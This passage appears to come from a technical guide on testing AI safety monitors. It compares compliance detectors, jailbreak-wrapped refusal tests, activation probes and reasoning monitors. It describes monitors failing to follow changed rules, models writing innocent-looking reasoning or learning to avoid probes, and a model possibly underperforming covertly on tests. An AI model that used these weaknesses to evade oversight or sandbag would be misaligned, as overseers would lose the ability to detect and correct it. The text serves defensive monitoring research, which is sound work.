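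| Rule: keep for at least one year | violation | allowed |

A detector that ignores the rule gives the same answer down each column, so it is right exactly half the time. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of this type, along with tests that deleted or replaced the rule. Only models that reasoned step by step passed. Every activation probe and safety classifier tested kept its accuracy when the rule was deleted. This was inevitable for the classifiers that never receive a rule. But one that does receive it, and correctly identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, hardly changed its verdict when the team swapped that clause for a permissive one.

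An operator who changes the definition of a violation can't assume that a monitor will follow the new definition, even if the monitor has access to it. Existing benchmarks may not reveal this problem. Sadhu and colleagues found that a classifier that counted words and never saw the rule could largely solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks.

To test a monitor for harmful requests, the operator can put the same jailbreak wording around harmful and harmless requests. Mishra and colleagues did this and added the share of harmful requests that a monitor missed to the share of harmless ones that it flagged. The total is 0 for a perfect monitor and 1 for guessing. Latent Guard, at its published threshold, scored between 0.78 and 0.96 on the 15 models, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50.

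A text classifier trained on the same examples is a useful comparison in any of these tests. Tsatsos found that probes clearly outperformed classifiers using only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts.

### Comparing scores with conduct

The most direct test is to record how the model responds to a set of harmful and benign prompts. The operator can repeat this every month and after each update, with reasoning on and off, and add sessions from the random audit of live traffic. People or a well-tested automated reviewer should judge the responses, because searching for refusal phrases can misclassify many of them.

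The operator can then take only the harmful prompts and calculate the AUROC, which is how often a prompt the model refused scores above one it answered. Because all these prompts are harmful, the AUROC shows how closely the scores follow the model's behaviour. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, it was 0.71 for Latent Guard at the end of the request and 0.90 at the end of the template.

How closely the score should agree with the model's refusals depends on the monitor's purpose. If the operator uses the score to predict refusals, agreement should be high, and a fall after an update means that the score has become a worse predictor. If the monitor is a check on the model's own decision, high agreement is a warning that both may fail on the same prompts. The figure to watch is then the monitor's recall on harmful requests that the model answered.

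### Internal signals when reasoning text says less

Developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Astra can also follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like much more often. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, while two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, managed only 16.1% and 1.7%. OpenAI expects to have much less confidence in its current monitoring if this trend continues, and is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

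Kaplan's results support that interest. Qwen's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so someone reading it would have missed the change that the internal readings showed. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking also caught cases that readers of the agents' reasoning had missed.

OpenAI's production monitors check the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and harmful actions usually leave evidence even if the reasoning contains none. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to solve a hidden mathematics problem while working on something else, and a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. The monitor was told what to look for, which makes the test easier than real use. Actions also reveal little when a model deliberately does badly on a test, and OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing that covertly.

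The main argument against relying on probes is that they need labelled examples of the behaviour. A person or language model reading a transcript can notice a kind of misconduct that nobody expected, while the lie probes on Llama-3.3-70B missed sycophantic lies completely. A reviewer also can't tell from a probe's score alone whether it reflects deception or a role-play. Kumar's results show that broader training data helps with the first problem, and having a reviewer read the transcripts of flagged cases helps with the second, but neither helps if the probe never flags the case.

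Penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, and penalising a probe's score can teach it to avoid that probe. Probes have the advantage that the operator can fit a new one to the same activations, as the September study did. But none of the public tests in this section used a model as capable as Astra, and OpenAI has published no detection rates for its own probes. The decline of reasoning text is therefore a good reason to develop internal monitors, but it isn't evidence that they can replace reasoning text.

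For now, it makes more sense to monitor both the probe's scores and the model's reasoning, and to review the sessions on which they disagree. If a probe gives a high score to a session with innocent-looking reasoning, a reviewer can check the model's actions and record what it did. Those records also provide labels of real behaviour, which most probes lack.
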